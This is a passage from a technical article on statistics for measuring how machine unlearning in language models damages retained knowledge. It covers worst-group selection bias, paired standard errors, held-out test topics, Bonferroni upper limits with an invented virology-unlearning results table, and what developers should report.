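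If introductory virology and medicine both have a weight of 2, but their penalty coefficients are 10 and 100, virology's limit rises by 0.1 and medicine's by 0.01. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses the same squared penalty to fine-tune language models with a limit on each example, and shows that the relaxed limits approach the original ones as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity. For a neural network, the weight is only a local estimate of the gain from loosening a limit, so the developer should check that estimate by training with the looser limit.

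In the example, accuracy on introductory virology stays about 9 points down on the validation examples, no matter how heavily the developer weights that topic. The developer raises the tolerance from 8 to 13 points to leave room for measurement error, and records the change before looking at the test questions.

### How chance produces a worst group

Choosing the worst group also favors groups that scored low by chance, as in the earlier example with 34 questions per subject. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and each subject is tested with 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the lowest score would typically be about 11 points below 60% by chance alone.

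A change measured with different questions before and after unlearning is noisier still. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models on the same questions. If a share $a$ of the answers changes from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

With $a = b = 6\%$ and 100 questions, this is 3.5 points. On multiple-choice questions, the developer can reduce the error further by comparing the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which Miller also recommends. The next table assumes that these probabilities vary by 15 points per question, and that unlearning has done no real damage.

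| Measurement | Standard error per subject | Apparent damage to the worst of 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions before and after | 6.9 points | 16 points |
| Same questions, right or wrong | 3.5 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, probability of the correct option | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| Same questions, worst subject chosen on one half and measured on the other | 4.9 points | 0 points on average |

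When the model writes out its answers, the developer can ask each question several times and average the scores. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

The method in the last row of the table removes the bias. The developer finds the most damaged subject using 50 questions from each subject, then measures its damage on the other 50, so luck in the first half doesn't affect the measurement. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that splitting widens the interval and doesn't guarantee choosing the right group. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some precision. If a different subject comes out worst in each half, there may be no clear worst subject. A subject that had really lost 30 points would come out worst in almost every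 split, although its interval would still be about 15 points either way. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, give a correction that allows valid intervals without splitting the data.

Noise also exaggerates the differences between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the variance of measured group scores exceeds the true variance by the average squared standard error. If measured damage has a standard deviation of 5 points across subjects and each standard error is 3.5, the true standard deviation is about $\sqrt{25-12} \approx 3.6$ points. Lum, Zhang and Bower also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, often miss the true value for measures of the differences between groups.

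These calculations assume independent questions. When several questions share a passage, the true standard error can be much larger. On one reading test, Miller found it was three times the usual estimate. Paraphrases cause the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, to check that the test finds no difference when there is none. A stricter check for unlearning would be to fine-tune the model on harmless text for the same number of steps, since any training changes some answers.

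### Testing on held-out groups

The final test should include both new questions from the trained groups and whole topics that the retain set left out. Peleg and colleagues sorted retained topics into 16 tiers by distance from the forgotten topic, and used the five most distant tiers only for testing. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget four topics, one after another, with five methods.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, lowest to highest |
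|---|---|---|
| Nearest tier, with related training examples | 44.0% | 17.3–38.7% |
| Five most distant tiers, without training examples | 57.2% | 45.4–56.4% |
| MMLU | 58.0% | 57.2–58.9% |

Training examples did not fully protect the nearest tier, and MMLU scores again did not show the damage. But the best method's drop from 44.0% to 38.7% is weak evidence of damage, because the scores are consistent with a 75-question test, on which the drop would be four questions.

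For the virology example, the developer could leave immunology, animal diseases and the history of epidemics out of the retain set and use them only for testing. The developer could also write test questions about the answers that the model should forget. Bushipaka and colleagues generated three new questions about each such answer. For example, when the model had to forget a particular person's connection with Paris, the new questions were about Paris.

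The next table gives invented results for the seven trained groups, using questions the model has not seen. Each group's upper limit is its measured damage plus 2.45 standard errors, which gives 95% confidence that no group's true damage exceeds its limit. The multiplier comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *FROC* (Goh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction when testing many unlearning settings against a limit on risk, but it scores retention only as an average.

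| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Damage | Upper limit | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory virology | 800 | 71.0 → 62.0% | 9.0 | 12.5 | 13 (originally 8) |
| Clinical medicine | 3,000 | 68.0 → 67.5% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| General biology | 2,000 | 74.0 → 73.0% | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 1,500 | 60.0 → 59.8% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Hazardous context | 1,000 | 70.0 → 66.0% | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5 |
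| Shared words | 800 | 82.0 → 81.0% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Unrelated skills | 10,000 | 65.0 → 64.9% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

The average damage over all 19,100 questions is 0.9 points. Six groups pass. Measured damage in the hazardous context group is within the tolerance, but its upper limit is not, so the developer cannot yet say that the model meets this floor. If the true damage is 4 points, showing that it is below 5 would take about 7,100 questions. Reducing the damage is probably easier, but the developer would then need fresh questions for the next test.

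Strict tolerances require large tests. Suppose a group has no real damage, 12% of its answers change, and its tolerance is 3 points. With 800 questions, it would pass only half the time. It would need about 1,900 questions to pass 90% of the time. A tolerance of 1 point would require nine times as many questions.

### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, covers part of what developers should disclose. It was written in consultation with 23 experts, and its checklist includes the number of questions, measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results that would prove the conclusions wrong. If some details are too sensitive to publish, it suggests that developers show them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publish that body's statement. A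 developer could do this for the hazardous virology questions and still publish the retained ones.

A report on retention should also give:

- the mean damage, and how it weights the groups
- the damage to every group, with the number of questions and an interval
- the worst group, and whether the developer chose it and measured it on separate questions
- the original tolerances and any later changes
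- the mean damage over a stated worst fraction of questions
- the level of forgetting at which the developer measured all of these.

When each answer is only right or wrong, chance can make the damage in the worst fraction of questions look large. If 4% of answers change from right to wrong, the worst tenth of questions has a mean damage of 40 points, even if those changes are random. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, corrected for this when testing how meaningless text before a question affects a model's answer. They collected 20 answers to each question with the text and 20 without it. To estimate the effect of chance, they drew both sets from the answers without the text, measured the apparent damage in the worst tenth, and subtracted it from the observed figure. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, average accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but the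 corrected fall in the worst tenth was 26.2 points.

The level of forgetting matters when comparing methods, because a method that removes less usually does less damage. Peleg and colleagues varied each method's learning rate and plotted retention against forgetting, so the methods can be compared at any chosen level. The test of forgetting also has to include different forms of question. In one of their experiments, direct questions revealed 4% of the target facts in a model unlearned with RMU, but counting facts revealed by any form of question raised this to 100%. Judged by direct questions alone, RMU would seem to do much less damage to retained abilities for a given level of forgetting than it really does.

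A high mean forget loss can also be misleading, because a few tokens with extreme losses can raise it while the model still predicts the rest well. Shilov and colleagues checked the loss on individual tokens and found that their method had raised loss across biology text generally. Developers who use loss to match methods by level of forgetting should publish the results of the same check.
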